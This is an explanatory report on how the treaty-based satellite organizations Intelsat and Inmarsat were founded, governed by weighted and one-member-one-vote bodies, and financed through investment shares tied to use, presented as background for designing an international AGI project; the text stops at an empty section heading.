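# Intelsat and Inmarsat: treaty organizations that sold satellite services, and what they suggest for an international AI project

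## What were Intelsat and Inmarsat, and why did governments set up businesses by treaty?

Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) and Inmarsat (the International Maritime Satellite Organization, renamed the International Mobile Satellite Organization in 1994) were international organizations that sold satellite communications. Intelsat, founded in 1964 and based in Washington, carried telephone calls, data and television between countries. Inmarsat, founded in 1979 and based in London, served ships at first and later aircraft and users on land. Gleason (1997) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* that Intelsat had 141 member states and Inmarsat had 80. Unlike most intergovernmental bodies of that size, which are funded by members' dues, they charged for a service worldwide, covered their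 costs and paid their owners a return. They also differed from most businesses, which belong to one state or to private shareholders.

People planning a joint AI project, in which several governments would develop frontier AI together, now study this history because advanced AI, like the satellite, is a strategically important commercial technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues for this comparison. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the argument into a draft treaty for "AGI", AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work.

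### What the satellites did

A communications satellite receives a radio signal from a station on the ground, amplifies it, and sends it to one or more other stations. An orbit 22,300 miles above the equator made this a practical business. A satellite there circles the earth in the time the earth takes to turn, so it remains above one spot and a dish on the ground can stay pointed at it. In 1945, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three of these "geostationary" satellites could serve nearly the whole globe.

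According to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, a satellite link costs the same over 200 miles as over 10,000, while a longer cable costs more. A single satellite can also send to as much as a third of the earth's surface at once, while a cable joins fixed points. The satellite's weakness is delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down, so a speaker waits roughly half a second for a reply.

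The treaties divided the equipment into two parts. The *space segment* consisted of the satellites and the facilities that track and control them, and the members paid for it jointly. The *earth stations*, which send and receive the traffic, stayed under national control, although each needed the organization's approval before it could use the satellites. A country therefore had to spend heavily on its own equipment before it could make its first satellite call. *Communications Satellites*, a short history by Whalen published by NASA, describes early stations with 100-foot dishes and supercooled amplifiers that cost as much as $10 million in 1960 dollars.

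### Parties, Signatories and one telephone call

Intelsat began with two agreements, both dated 20 August 1964. Governments that signed the first became *Parties*. Each Party then either signed the second agreement itself or named a telecommunications body, public or private, to sign it. That body, the *Signatory*, put up the capital, shared in the earnings and dealt with the organization from day to day. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025), an account by a former official of both organizations, shows how mixed the Signatories were. Britain's was the General Post Office and West Germany's was the Bundespost, while Italy and Japan were represented by the companies Telespazio and KDD. The US Signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private firm that Congress had created for the purpose. Inmarsat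 later copied the arrangement, again with Comsat as the US Signatory.

A call from the United States to France, an example also used in GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), shows each party's role. The caller's telephone company carries the call over land to a US earth station and pays Comsat for the satellite link. Comsat has bought that capacity from Intelsat at a price per unit that the treaty calls a utilization charge. The earth station sends the signal to an Intelsat satellite over the Atlantic, which relays it to an earth station in France. The French Signatory, which buys capacity from Intelsat for its own end of the link, then passes the call into the French network.

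Intelsat did not deal with either person on the call. It was a wholesaler, or in Gleason's phrase a "carrier's carrier". The Signatories both owned Intelsat and retailed its services, and they and their national regulators set the price the public paid. The 1964 treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), left "divisions of revenues" to direct negotiation between the carriers, so the American and French carriers decided between themselves how to divide the caller's money.

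### Why Washington did not leave it to AT&T

In 1960 AT&T, the private company that dominated American telephone service, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite, with a working satellite system to follow soon after. Whalen recounts that the request surprised the government, which had no policy on the matter.

According to Forethought, officials disliked the prospect of an AT&T monopoly, which they expected would use medium-altitude satellites and serve only developed countries. Satellites at that height move across the sky, so a system needs dozens of them, and ground stations must track them. The State Department also did not want a telephone company negotiating with foreign governments on such an important question.

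Officials and senators disagreed about what to do instead. The State and Justice departments favored public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it thought legislation would be slow. In the Senate, Estes Kefauver insisted on a public body and filibustered the bill, while Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead. When Kennedy sent the government's own bill to Congress, he called the subject "essentially private enterprise in character" but of vital importance to national and international interests. He got a compromise along those lines.

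The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized Comsat, a corporation "for profit which will not be an agency" of the government. It reserved half of Comsat's shares for telecommunications carriers and offered the rest to the public. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. No single carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could own a large part of Comsat without controlling it. The President supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments, and the FCC regulated its business at home. Investors did not mind these restrictions, and Johnson (1964), in *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board*, counted 130,000 stockholders after eighteen months.

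The response to a feared AT&T monopoly was largely to create another monopoly. GAO describes Intelsat and Inmarsat as essentially international monopolies, which their member governments protected while the systems grew. Washington and AT&T disagreed about who would control the system and which countries it would reach.

### Risk, foreign monopolies and the Cold War

Official accounts often give technical risk as the reason for forming a consortium. GAO notes that when Congress passed the 1962 act, many people thought the technology was too risky for a private company to attempt alone. Their caution was reasonable, since the Defense Department cancelled Advent, its own communications satellite, that same year, and in February 1963 NASA lost the first Syncom, a small experimental satellite meant for the 24-hour orbit. The founders of Intelsat planned to spend $200 million before anyone knew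 which kind of satellite would work best.

Still, risk only partly explains why governments used a treaty. AT&T had volunteered, and Comsat raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering. Whalen, in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, concludes that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of the technology privately and that a market existed before the government stepped in. Risk is a good reason for telephone companies to share costs, but they could have done that by contract, as AT&T and its European partners already did with undersea cables.

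The way other countries ran their telephone systems is a better explanation for the treaty. An international call needs a network at each end, and in most countries the government ran the telephone network itself or gave one company a monopoly. A working American satellite could not deliver a call to Paris unless the French authorities built or licensed an earth station and connected it to their network.

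In Pelton's account, the United States first thought that Comsat might sign a series of bilateral deals, but the European governments formed a bloc and insisted on an international organization. Forethought instead emphasizes that Washington had committed itself to a cooperative system without substantial foreign pressure, and that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival before they realized they lacked the technology. The two accounts are compatible if the decision to cooperate is separated from the form that cooperation took. The 1962 act already called for a system built "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", but it also allowed Comsat to own and run one by itself. In return for access to their networks, the Europeans could get joint ownership through a treaty body, with voting shares to match. Because there were two agreements instead of one, a postal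 ministry and a private corporation could sit on the same committee.

The United States was also competing with the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson's reply recommended both a Moon landing and a global communications satellite system. Kennedy proposed both to Congress in May, in the speech now famous for the Moon. Cochetti (2024) points out that most people forget he also requested another $50 million for communications satellites. The Americans were behind in rockets but ahead in communications satellites, so this was a contest they could win quickly.

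The United States wanted influence in countries that had recently become independent. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications*, asked for a system that would give "particular attention" to newly developing nations, and the 1962 act repeated the instruction. A firm left to itself would presumably have started with the busy North Atlantic routes and reached poorer countries late, if at all. An American firm selling to these countries would also have been weaker propaganda than an organization they could join and partly own.

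American negotiators told Soviet officials at a meeting that the United States, having pioneered the technology, would inevitably have the main influence in Intelsat's early years, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Soviet officials listened and asked few questions. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

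These motives shaped the permanent treaty. The organization's prime objective in the text of that agreement, INTELSAT (1971), is to provide satellite capacity "on a commercial basis" and "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". The commercial basis suited Comsat's shareholders, and non-discriminatory access suited the foreign policy that had produced Comsat.

### From Early Bird to global coverage

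Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite from Hughes before the 1964 agreements were signed, and those agreements made it the manager of the whole system. Comsat had based its original financing on dozens of medium-altitude satellites, but after later Syncom satellites worked, it settled on the 24-hour orbit, where it needed only a handful.

The Hughes satellite, Early Bird, was launched on 6 April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. It had less than twice the capacity of the newest transatlantic telephone cable in 1965, which added 138 circuits at $365,000 each, by Gleason's figures. The first such cable, laid in 1956, carried 36 calls. Whalen credits Early Bird with almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at nearly a tenth of the price, which somewhat overstates its advantage. Like a cable, the satellite linked one pair of points at a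 time.

The next generations of satellites changed that. By 1969 Intelsat had three satellites over the Atlantic and three over the Pacific. Each had up to 1,200 circuits and could connect many stations at once. A seventh satellite, over the Indian Ocean, completed the global system days before the Moon landing in July, which some 500 million people watched.

### Inmarsat and safety at sea

Inmarsat was created to give ships at sea, which cables could not reach, a more reliable way to communicate. Ships in mid-ocean depended on long-range radio, which could fail with distance and atmospheric conditions, sometimes when the crew needed to call for help. In 1973 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decided to establish a satellite system for ships. Governments adopted the Inmarsat convention in London on 3 September 1976. It entered into force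 in July 1979, and service began in 1982, according to IMSO, the small intergovernmental body that remains from Inmarsat. IMSO (2026), in a statement for the convention's fiftieth anniversary, says the IMO's main aim was to improve maritime safety.

A distress network has to work everywhere and at all hours, but it earns nothing from rescues. Gleason writes that Inmarsat's founders wanted better distress and safety communication "without cost to participating governments", which largely explains why they set up a business. The convention also stated that Inmarsat would serve the management of ships and carry ordinary calls and messages to and from people aboard. Shipowners and passengers would pay for these services, and the same satellites could carry the emergency traffic.

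GAO's explanation for both organizations, the risks of an untested technology, is hard to accept for Inmarsat. Comsat launched Marisat, a satellite service for the US Navy and other maritime customers, in February 1976, seven months before governments adopted the Inmarsat convention. Inmarsat started by leasing capacity on Marisat and a European counterpart, and did not launch its own satellite until October 1990. By then the technology was proven and a company was already selling the service. But a commercial service could not by itself guarantee every seafaring state that distress calls would get through, whatever one company or navy chose to do with its satellites.

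Both organizations later became private companies, under pressure from competitors and some of their members. Inmarsat did so first. It had 86 member states at the time, according to IMSO's *Today marks the 25th anniversary of a pivotal moment in maritime history* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | US Communications Satellite Act authorizes Comsat |
| August 1964 | Interim agreements create Intelsat, with Comsat as manager |
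| April 1965 | Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, reaches orbit |
| July 1969 | Intelsat achieves global coverage |
| February 1973 | Definitive agreements replace the interim ones |
| July 1979 | Inmarsat convention enters into force |
| April 1999 | Inmarsat transfers its business to a private company |
| July 2001 | Intelsat transfers its business to a private company |

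## How was control divided among member states?

Some Intelsat members used its satellites far more than others, so the founders weighted votes by traffic. Under the 1964 agreement, each Signatory had a *quota*, a percentage that set both its share of the capital and its votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which ran the system. One member held most of the votes for the first nine years. The permanent agreement of 1973 ended that majority and added two bodies in which every member had one vote.

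### The 1964 quotas

Negotiators based the quotas mainly on estimates of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites might carry in 1968. A committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the body that coordinates telecommunications between countries, had produced the estimates in Rome in 1963, and traffic experts refined them in Montreal in April 1964. US officials explained the method in a proposal of October 1967, which appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, and called the estimates "preliminary and incomplete". The method also favored the United States because, as Forethought notes, it counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometers, including traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

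The opening US share was probably 61.0 percent. Forethought gives 60.1, which seems to be the same number with two digits reversed. The annex to the agreement, in the UK Foreign Office printing, lists Comsat at 61.0 in both English and French, and the nineteen founding quotas add up to 100 only with that figure. The rule on new members also supports 61.0. Their quotas could total at most 17 percent, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so each founder kept at least 83 percent of its original votes. For the United States, 83 percent of 61.0 is 50.6, close to the minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1, the minimum would have been 49.9, and the United States could have lost its majority.

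The Committee had to try for unanimity first. If it could not agree, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary questions, and Comsat had that majority by itself. Comsat needed other members only to attend, because a quorum required representatives with at least 8.5 votes besides Comsat's. Approving an individual earth station was an ordinary question, so in principle Comsat alone could decide whether a country's station connected to the satellites.

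Fourteen listed matters needed wider support, with the votes in favor exceeding the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. The list included the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the terms for new members and Comsat's own pay as manager. If the Committee had not decided within sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the type of satellite for the first global system and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The margin for charges and Comsat's pay stayed at 12.5.

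The number of votes needed to pass a listed measure was set at a margin above the largest member's vote. At the start, a measure needed 73.5 votes and the members other than the United States had 39 in total, so no listed measure could pass without the United States.

### Which allies could block

Suppose that in 1964 Comsat wanted to award a satellite contract worth more than $500,000, which required the Committee's approval, and some allies objected. Comsat needed 12.5 of the 39 votes it did not control, so the objectors needed more than 26.5 to block the contract. Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. Together they had 20.6, so they also needed the votes of smaller countries. The table assumes that every founding member had a representative on the Committee and that every member not listed as opposed sided with Comsat.

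| Members opposed | Votes left to join Comsat | Margin of 12.5 | Margin of 8.5, after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 30.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Britain, France and West Germany | 18.4 | Passes | Passes |
| Those three plus Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and Spain | 12.0 | Blocked | Passes |
| All fifteen European members | 8.5 | Blocked | Passes |
| All fifteen European members plus Japan | 6.5 | Blocked | Blocked |

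A united Europe could therefore delay the contract for sixty days but could not block it permanently. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, just enough to meet the lower margin and to make a quorum if every European member stayed away. This was probably not a coincidence, since Forethought reports that the United States insisted on bringing those three countries into the talks as a counterweight to the European bloc. Britain had 8.4 votes, a tenth of a vote too few to meet the lower margin alone.

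Europe's power to delay also weakened as membership grew. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the full 12.5 percent that the United States needed to pass any listed measure without European votes. Yugoslavia became the 74th member in February 1970 with a quota of 0.10 percent, according to Comsat's *Yugoslavia joins INTELSAT* (1970). But a member that small could vote only as part of a group that held at least 1.5 percent, and US officials acknowledged in 1967 that a number of small members had no representative, so voting power probably shifted more slowly than the quotas alone would suggest.

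### Comsat as manager

The United States had further influence because Comsat also managed the system, under policies that the Committee set. Comsat prepared the annual budgets and recommended what type of satellite to build. It chose most of the contractors, signed the contracts in its own name and collected the members' payments.

The Committee could reject large contracts. It could also send technicians nominated by members to help assess designs, though Comsat had to approve the technicians chosen. In practice, Comsat's staff framed most of the major questions, and Comsat then cast the largest vote on them. Other members had reason to object even when they trusted the engineering, because Comsat also answered to its own shareholders.

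### Why Washington agreed to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. It required the Committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the Committee's report. The permanent organization had to be open to all ITU members, protect existing investments, and give all its own members a chance to help set general policy. American negotiators therefore promised to reopen the terms of the same agreement that gave them their majority.

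Forethought explains the promise as the United States giving up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Both sides expected America's technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect better terms if they waited. The decisions that mattered most to Washington, above all the choice of satellite, would come early. A temporary agreement among a few allies also let the founders start without the United Nations or the developing countries, which US officials expected to demand one vote per country.

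Forethought calls the commitment largely a concession to Europe. But the United States had planned a temporary agreement before formal talks began. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports that US officials had shown a draft "Interim Agreement" in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome before a February 1964 conference in Rome. The American delegation was to explore both interim and permanent arrangements at that conference but had no authority to negotiate either, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*. The Europeans may have won the promise of a new conference, but the United States also wanted an agreement it could sign quickly.

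The promise of a permanent agreement did fairly little to limit US control, because the interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until it was replaced. The negotiators were supposed to aim for 1 January 1970, but the new agreement took effect in February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

The United States also tried to keep much of its control permanently. In October 1967, US officials proposed that no member cast more than 50 percent of the votes, that every substantive decision require two-thirds of the votes, and that Comsat remain manager. With half the votes, the United States could have blocked any substantive decision, including one to replace Comsat. The US delegation took the same positions to the conference that opened in February 1969, although its papers list an FCC draft from January titled "Manager - Fall Back Position".

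The talks lasted more than two years. Japan and Australia, two of the countries that the United States had brought in in 1964 to balance Europe, proposed the compromise on which the final text was based. At the last session, in 1971, changes to the unresolved parts needed a two-thirds majority, and the conference was far larger than the group that had written the interim agreement.

### What changed in 1973

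The permanent agreement reduced American control in two ways and gave members a legal means of building rival systems (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

The agreement that created Intelsat's Board of Governors limited any one member to 40 percent of the Board's votes, however much traffic that member had. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors, so a governor for a group of small countries gained as much as the governor for Britain. For example, if a member's share entitled it to 50 percent on a board of 21, each of the other 20 governors would gain half a percentage point.

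The cap matters less than a second rule that summaries of the agreement often omit. The Board could approve a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40 percent could block only the first route by itself, since the others held just 60 percent. On a board of 24, any 21 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed at least three other governors to vote with it to block a decision, which it had been able to do alone in 1964.

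Comsat lost control of Intelsat's management in stages. Its management contract ran until February 1979, six years after the agreement took effect. At first Intelsat had only a Secretary General, who could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A Director General had to take over by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended. After that, the Director General still had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", so Comsat could compete for it.

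The third change concerned separate systems. In 1964 the members had committed themselves to a single global system and agreed no procedure for building others. Under the 1973 agreement a member could build its own, subject to a review that depended on the purpose:

- For domestic services, it had to consult the Board about technical interference only.
- For international public services such as telephone calls, it had to consult the Assembly of Parties about interference and about whether the system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm".
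- For specialized services such as radio navigation, it had to supply information to the Assembly, which looked only at technical compatibility.
- Systems built solely for national security needed no review.

The Assembly or the Board had six months to respond, and could only make recommendations. Even so, delegations argued about what would count as a refusal. In the Assembly, decisions of substance needed two-thirds of the members present and voting. On one reading, the Assembly rejected a system only if two-thirds voted against it. According to a letter in the US State Department's published records, the United States and other important delegations thought that a system failed unless two-thirds voted in favor. An evenly split vote would therefore be a rejection on the second reading but not on the first. The answer mattered to the Europeans because Washington had already given them preliminary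 assurances about what it would do after a negative finding. The final text did not settle the question, and provided only for "findings" in the form of recommendations.

### Intelsat's permanent bodies

The 1973 agreement separated questions for governments from questions for investors. Governments met in the *Assembly of Parties*, normally every two years, with one vote each. The Assembly was formally Intelsat's principal organ, but it had no power over budgets or contracts. It could give its views on general policy, approve amendments to the treaty, judge satellite systems separate from Intelsat's and confirm the Director General. No body could interfere with another's treaty powers.

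The investors met every year in the *Meeting of Signatories*, where each also had one vote. (Forethought's summary table gives this body weighted votes, but the treaty and GAO's account contradict it.) The Meeting acted on the Board's recommendations to set general rules for earth stations, capacity allotment and charges. Each year it also set the minimum investment share that entitled a Signatory to a seat on the Board.

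The *Board of Governors* ran the business. It approved budgets and contracts, set the actual charges, and met at least four times a year. Its votes followed investment shares, which after 1973 were based on each Signatory's recent use of the satellites. Ordinary domestic use did not count toward votes, but domestic calls across the high seas did, so traffic between Hawaii and the American mainland added to the United States' votes.

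A Signatory could get onto the Board in three ways. It could hold a large enough investment share on its own, combine shares with others to reach the same minimum, or join at least four others from its ITU region, however little they had invested. The Meeting was supposed to set the minimum so that the first two routes filled about twenty seats. The agreement limited regional seats to two per region and five in all. A group of poor countries with almost no traffic could therefore question the managers and count toward the "all but three" majority, even though its weighted vote was tiny.

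The *Director General*, whom the Board appointed and could remove for cause, managed the staff in Washington and answered to the Board.

By June 1996, the American share had fallen far below the 40 percent cap that the negotiators had set. GAO put Comsat's share at 19 percent, still the largest on the Board of 27 governors. To block a decision, Comsat now needed the support of at least three other governors who together held more than 14 percent of the votes.

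The American governor formally represented Comsat, a private investor, but three government agencies decided how Comsat would use those votes on matters of policy. GAO describes how the State Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC agreed on a position, with advice from the company, and then told it how to vote.

Amending the treaty also required broad agreement. After two-thirds of the Assembly approved a change, it took effect only if it was ratified either by two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 percent of the states, whatever their shares. As on the Board, a large investor could hold up a change that many others wanted, but not one that nearly all of them wanted.

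### Inmarsat's version

Inmarsat had a simpler structure, with no equivalent of Intelsat's Meeting of Signatories. Each government had one vote in an Assembly that met every two years. A Council of up to 22 Signatories, some representing groups of Signatories, ran the business. Investment shares determined most of the seats and all of the voting weights, and the rules guaranteed some geographical spread. A Directorate in London managed daily operations and reported to the Council.

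Comsat was also the largest investor and user in Inmarsat, with a 23 percent share in 1996. That was larger than its share in Intelsat, but it did not give Comsat enough votes to pass a decision alone.

### Did the votes matter?

Members of both organizations tried to avoid formal votes. Intelsat's agreements of 1964 and 1973 required first the Committee and later the Board to seek unanimity before voting. Forethought reports that the Committee made most of its decisions unanimously even while the United States held a majority. In 1996 GAO found that all of Intelsat's decision-making bodies, and both of Inmarsat's, aimed for consensus.

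The voting rules could have mattered even when decisions were unanimous, because members negotiate differently when they know who would win a vote. A European delegate who opposed Comsat on an ordinary question in 1966 was certain to lose, and so might reasonably have accepted a small concession and agreed. The minutes of a unanimous decision don't show whether members were persuaded or had no hope of winning. The governments evidently thought the rules mattered, since they spent years bargaining over them and in 1964 set a threshold to match the exact total of three countries' quotas.

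Members that could form a majority also had good reasons not to use it. The members were Intelsat's customers, so outvoting a large one could cost the organization revenue. A member could withdraw on three months' notice or, where cables existed, send more of its calls by cable.

Influence also came from outside the voting rules. Over the years, Intelsat's members agreed that rival satellite systems could carry more and more traffic without causing Intelsat significant economic harm. A State Department official speaking to GAO attributed this to US pressure. The United States had only one vote among well over a hundred in the Assembly that made those findings, so its votes cannot explain the result. But Intelsat's largest customer was based in the United States, as were several companies that wanted to compete with Intelsat.

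The evidence that consensus slowed decisions is limited. GAO reports that many Signatories thought the organizations could not respond quickly to changing markets, because decisions often required agreement among numerous members with different interests. GAO's source for this was Comsat, which invested in the organizations and competed with private satellite companies. GAO gave no figures for how long decisions took or how much business was lost to delays. Some of the delay also came from the treaty's own timing rules, because the Assembly normally met every two years and an amendment could not take effect until at least eight months after the Assembly approved it.

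Intelsat moved quickly at first, going from signature to global coverage in five years under the same instruction to seek unanimity. But it began with nineteen founding members, a manager with wide powers and one member that could force most decisions through if talks failed. By 1996 it had 139 member countries, and no governor held even a fifth of the votes. Consensus probably became slower because there were more members to satisfy and holdouts had less reason to fear being outvoted. Inmarsat had a somewhat smaller governing board and still deadlocked in 1997.

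## How did capital and revenue move between members?

Intelsat's Signatories were both its owners and its customers. They supplied capital and paid utilization charges, and Intelsat returned some of the charges to them as investors. The members regularly reset each Signatory's *investment share*, its percentage of the capital, to match its percentage of the use, so a Signatory with a tenth of the traffic supplied about a tenth of the capital.

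Intelsat's rules are in the Operating Agreement, which the Signatories concluded alongside the 1971 treaty. The full English text appears in the Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998), the law by which Cyprus ratified it. Inmarsat's equivalent, the *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), uses much of the same wording, adapted for a service for ships.

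### Capital contributions

The Board of Governors decided how much capital Intelsat needed, and under Article 4 each Signatory had to contribute in proportion to its investment share. The money paid for designing and building the satellites and for Intelsat's other property. A Signatory that had opposed a new series of satellites still owed its percentage if the Board approved the series, plus interest if it paid late. Article 11 kept the cost of developing rockets out of Intelsat's accounts, so governments that wanted a launch industry had to pay for it themselves.

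Article 5 limited what the Board could commit by capping the sum of members' net contributions (what they had paid in minus what Intelsat had repaid) and the amounts Intelsat still owed under its contracts, initially at $500 million. The Board could raise this ceiling by up to 10 percent on its own. A larger increase needed approval from the Meeting of Signatories, where each Signatory had one vote, so the large investors on the Board could not commit the small ones to unlimited spending. According to Comsat's *Form 10-K* (1994), its annual filing for US investors, Intelsat had contractual commitments of about $1,725 million at the end of 1993. That was more than three times the original ceiling, so the Meeting must have agreed to raise it substantially. Inmarsat's ceiling started at $200 million. Its small investors had less protection because the Council, where voting power depended on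 investment, could change the ceiling alone.

Almost all the capital had to come from the members. Article 10 allowed Intelsat to take out loans only in "exceptional circumstances", and any loan counted toward the ceiling. The Signatories also lacked the limited liability that a company's shareholders normally have. If a tribunal ordered Intelsat to pay a claim that its insurance did not fully cover, Article 18 required the Signatories to pay the rest in proportion to their shares, even if this took them over the ceiling.

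### Measuring use and resetting shares

Under Article 6, Intelsat measured use in money, which let it add up telephone circuits, television channels and data links. It divided the charges each Signatory owed for the previous six months by the number of days they covered to get an average daily bill. Each Signatory's percentage of the total of these daily bills became its investment share.

Dividing by days kept new users from receiving a smaller share just because they had connected recently. If one Signatory owed $9 million for 180 days, and another that had just connected its first earth station owed $5 million for 100 days, both averaged $50,000 a day and would receive the same share. Intelsat ignored any Signatory's charges that covered fewer than ninety days, so a short burst of traffic could not change a country's share.

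Intelsat reset the shares every 1 March and whenever a Signatory joined or left. A Signatory that had just started using its own earth station could request a reset after ninety days. Votes changed later than capital because the March shares did not affect Board seats and votes until the next annual Meeting of Signatories.

Every Signatory had to hold a share of at least 0.05 percent, even if it did not use the satellites. That minimum came to $250,000 with capital at the original ceiling, and to about $840,000 at the end of 1993, when Comsat put Intelsat's total equity at about $1,687 million. This was a modest price of entry for a national telephone company. Under Article V of the treaty (United Nations Treaty Series), all applicants paid the same rate for the same type of service, however little they had invested.

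When shares changed, the members in effect bought and sold parts of Intelsat among themselves. Article 7 valued the organization at the original cost of its assets, minus depreciation and debts. Signatories whose shares had risen paid for the increase, and Intelsat passed the money to those whose shares had fallen. In March 1994, for example, Comsat's share fell from 21.8 to 20.2 percent. Based on Intelsat's equity two months earlier, the other members would have owed Comsat about $27 million. Intelsat made the same kind of adjustment when the agreement took effect in 1973, so founders whose quotas exceeded their measured use lost votes but received money for the capital they gave up.

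This valuation favored countries that joined late. A telephone company that became a Signatory in 1990 bought in at roughly book value and paid no premium for a network that was by then proven and carrying traffic worldwide. The members that had taken the risks of the 1960s could not sell their shares for more than book value, so any reward for those risks had to come from the yearly return.

### Who was paid first

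Article 8 required the Board to set charges high enough to cover operating costs, any cash reserve the Board thought necessary, the gradual repayment of members' investment as the satellites aged, and *compensation for use of capital*, which was the return on members' money. The Board had to set the rate of return "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets", after including an allowance for risk. Comsat reported in 1994 that Intelsat calculated its charges to yield between 16 and 18 percent before tax.

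The return was pre-tax because Article 11 excluded members' income taxes from Intelsat's costs. A post office that paid no tax could keep its whole return, while a private company such as Comsat owed part of its return to its government in tax.

Intelsat had to use its revenue in this order:

1. operating, maintenance and administrative costs
2. operating funds that the Board considered necessary
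3. repayment of capital to Signatories, in proportion to their investment shares
4. money owed to Signatories that had withdrawn
5. compensation for use of capital, also in proportion to investment shares, from whatever remained

A revenue shortfall reduced the members' return first, but they kept their claim to the unpaid amount because Article 7 added it to the organization's value at the next reset. A Signatory whose share was shrinking therefore recovered the overdue return on the part it sold.

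Under Intelsat's Operating Agreement, customers' charges were supposed to cover operating costs. If revenue fell short of those costs, the Board could use its reserves, borrow, or call on the Signatories for more capital. Members' contributions therefore paid for operations only as a fallback, although GAO describes them as covering the costs of operations as well as satellites. Inmarsat used the same order of payments, but its Council could change it.

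### A worked example

An invented example shows how these rules affected one member. Suppose Intelsat has capital of 1,000, yearly operating costs of 200 and depreciation of 100. The Board wants a return of 14 percent, or 140, so it sets charges to bring in 440.

A member with half the use and half the capital pays 220. It gets back 120, of which 50 is repayment of capital and 70 is its return. Its net cost is 100, which is half the operating cost. Article 9 required Intelsat to keep transfers to a minimum, so the member might send only the 100.

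Now suppose the member's use rises to 60 percent before Intelsat resets the shares, while total charges stay at 440. The member pays 264 and still gets back 120. Its net cost is 144, which is 24 more than 60 percent of the operating cost.

The extra 24 is in effect rent. The member uses 60 percent of the satellites but owns only 50 percent, so it is using 100 of other members' capital. It pays them 14 as a return on that capital and 10 for its depreciation. The table also shows the other members' position and what happens after the reset, assuming total capital is still 1,000.

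| Member | Share of use | Share of capital | Pays | Gets back | Net cost | Its part of operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use matches capital | 50% | 50% | 220 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Use has grown | 60% | 50% | 264 | 120 | 144 | 120 |
| All other members at that point | 40% | 50% | 176 | 120 | 56 | 80 |
| Growing member after the reset | 60% | 60% | 264 | 144 | 120 | 120 |

The general rule is:

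net cost = (share of use × operating cost) + (share of use − share of capital) × (depreciation + return)

When the two shares are equal, the second part is zero, and the return moves no money between members. If the Board raised the target return to 20 percent, total charges would rise to 500, and the member with half the use and half the capital would pay 250, get back 150 and still bear a net cost of 100. If revenue fell short and reached only 350, the member would pay 175, get back 75 and again bear 100.

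Comsat similarly told its shareholders that it earned a return on "capital used by another Signatory" or by customers who owned no part of Intelsat.

### Why the members wanted shares to match use

Intelsat's governors represented organizations that were both shareholders and customers. This gave them less reason to fight over prices than in an ordinary company, where shareholders usually want higher prices and customers want lower ones. A higher return mostly increased both the charges a governor's own organization paid and the payments it received.

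The formula also determined in advance who would pay for expansion. If traffic across the Pacific grew faster than elsewhere, the Signatories that sent it would supply a growing share of the capital for new satellites and gain votes on how to spend it. The members did not have to agree on a traffic forecast, as the founders had in 1964, because each year's bills showed how much each Signatory had used the system.

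But users that were not Signatories paid the same charges and received nothing back. In the example, an outside user with a tenth of the traffic would pay 44, of which 20 would cover its part of the operating cost and 24 would go to the members. The return also moved money within each country. When a US telephone company bought a circuit from Comsat, the price included Intelsat's return, but only Comsat received the payments Intelsat made to investors. A high target return could therefore matter a great deal to telephone callers even though it moved little money between Signatories.

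### Lags and unwilling investors

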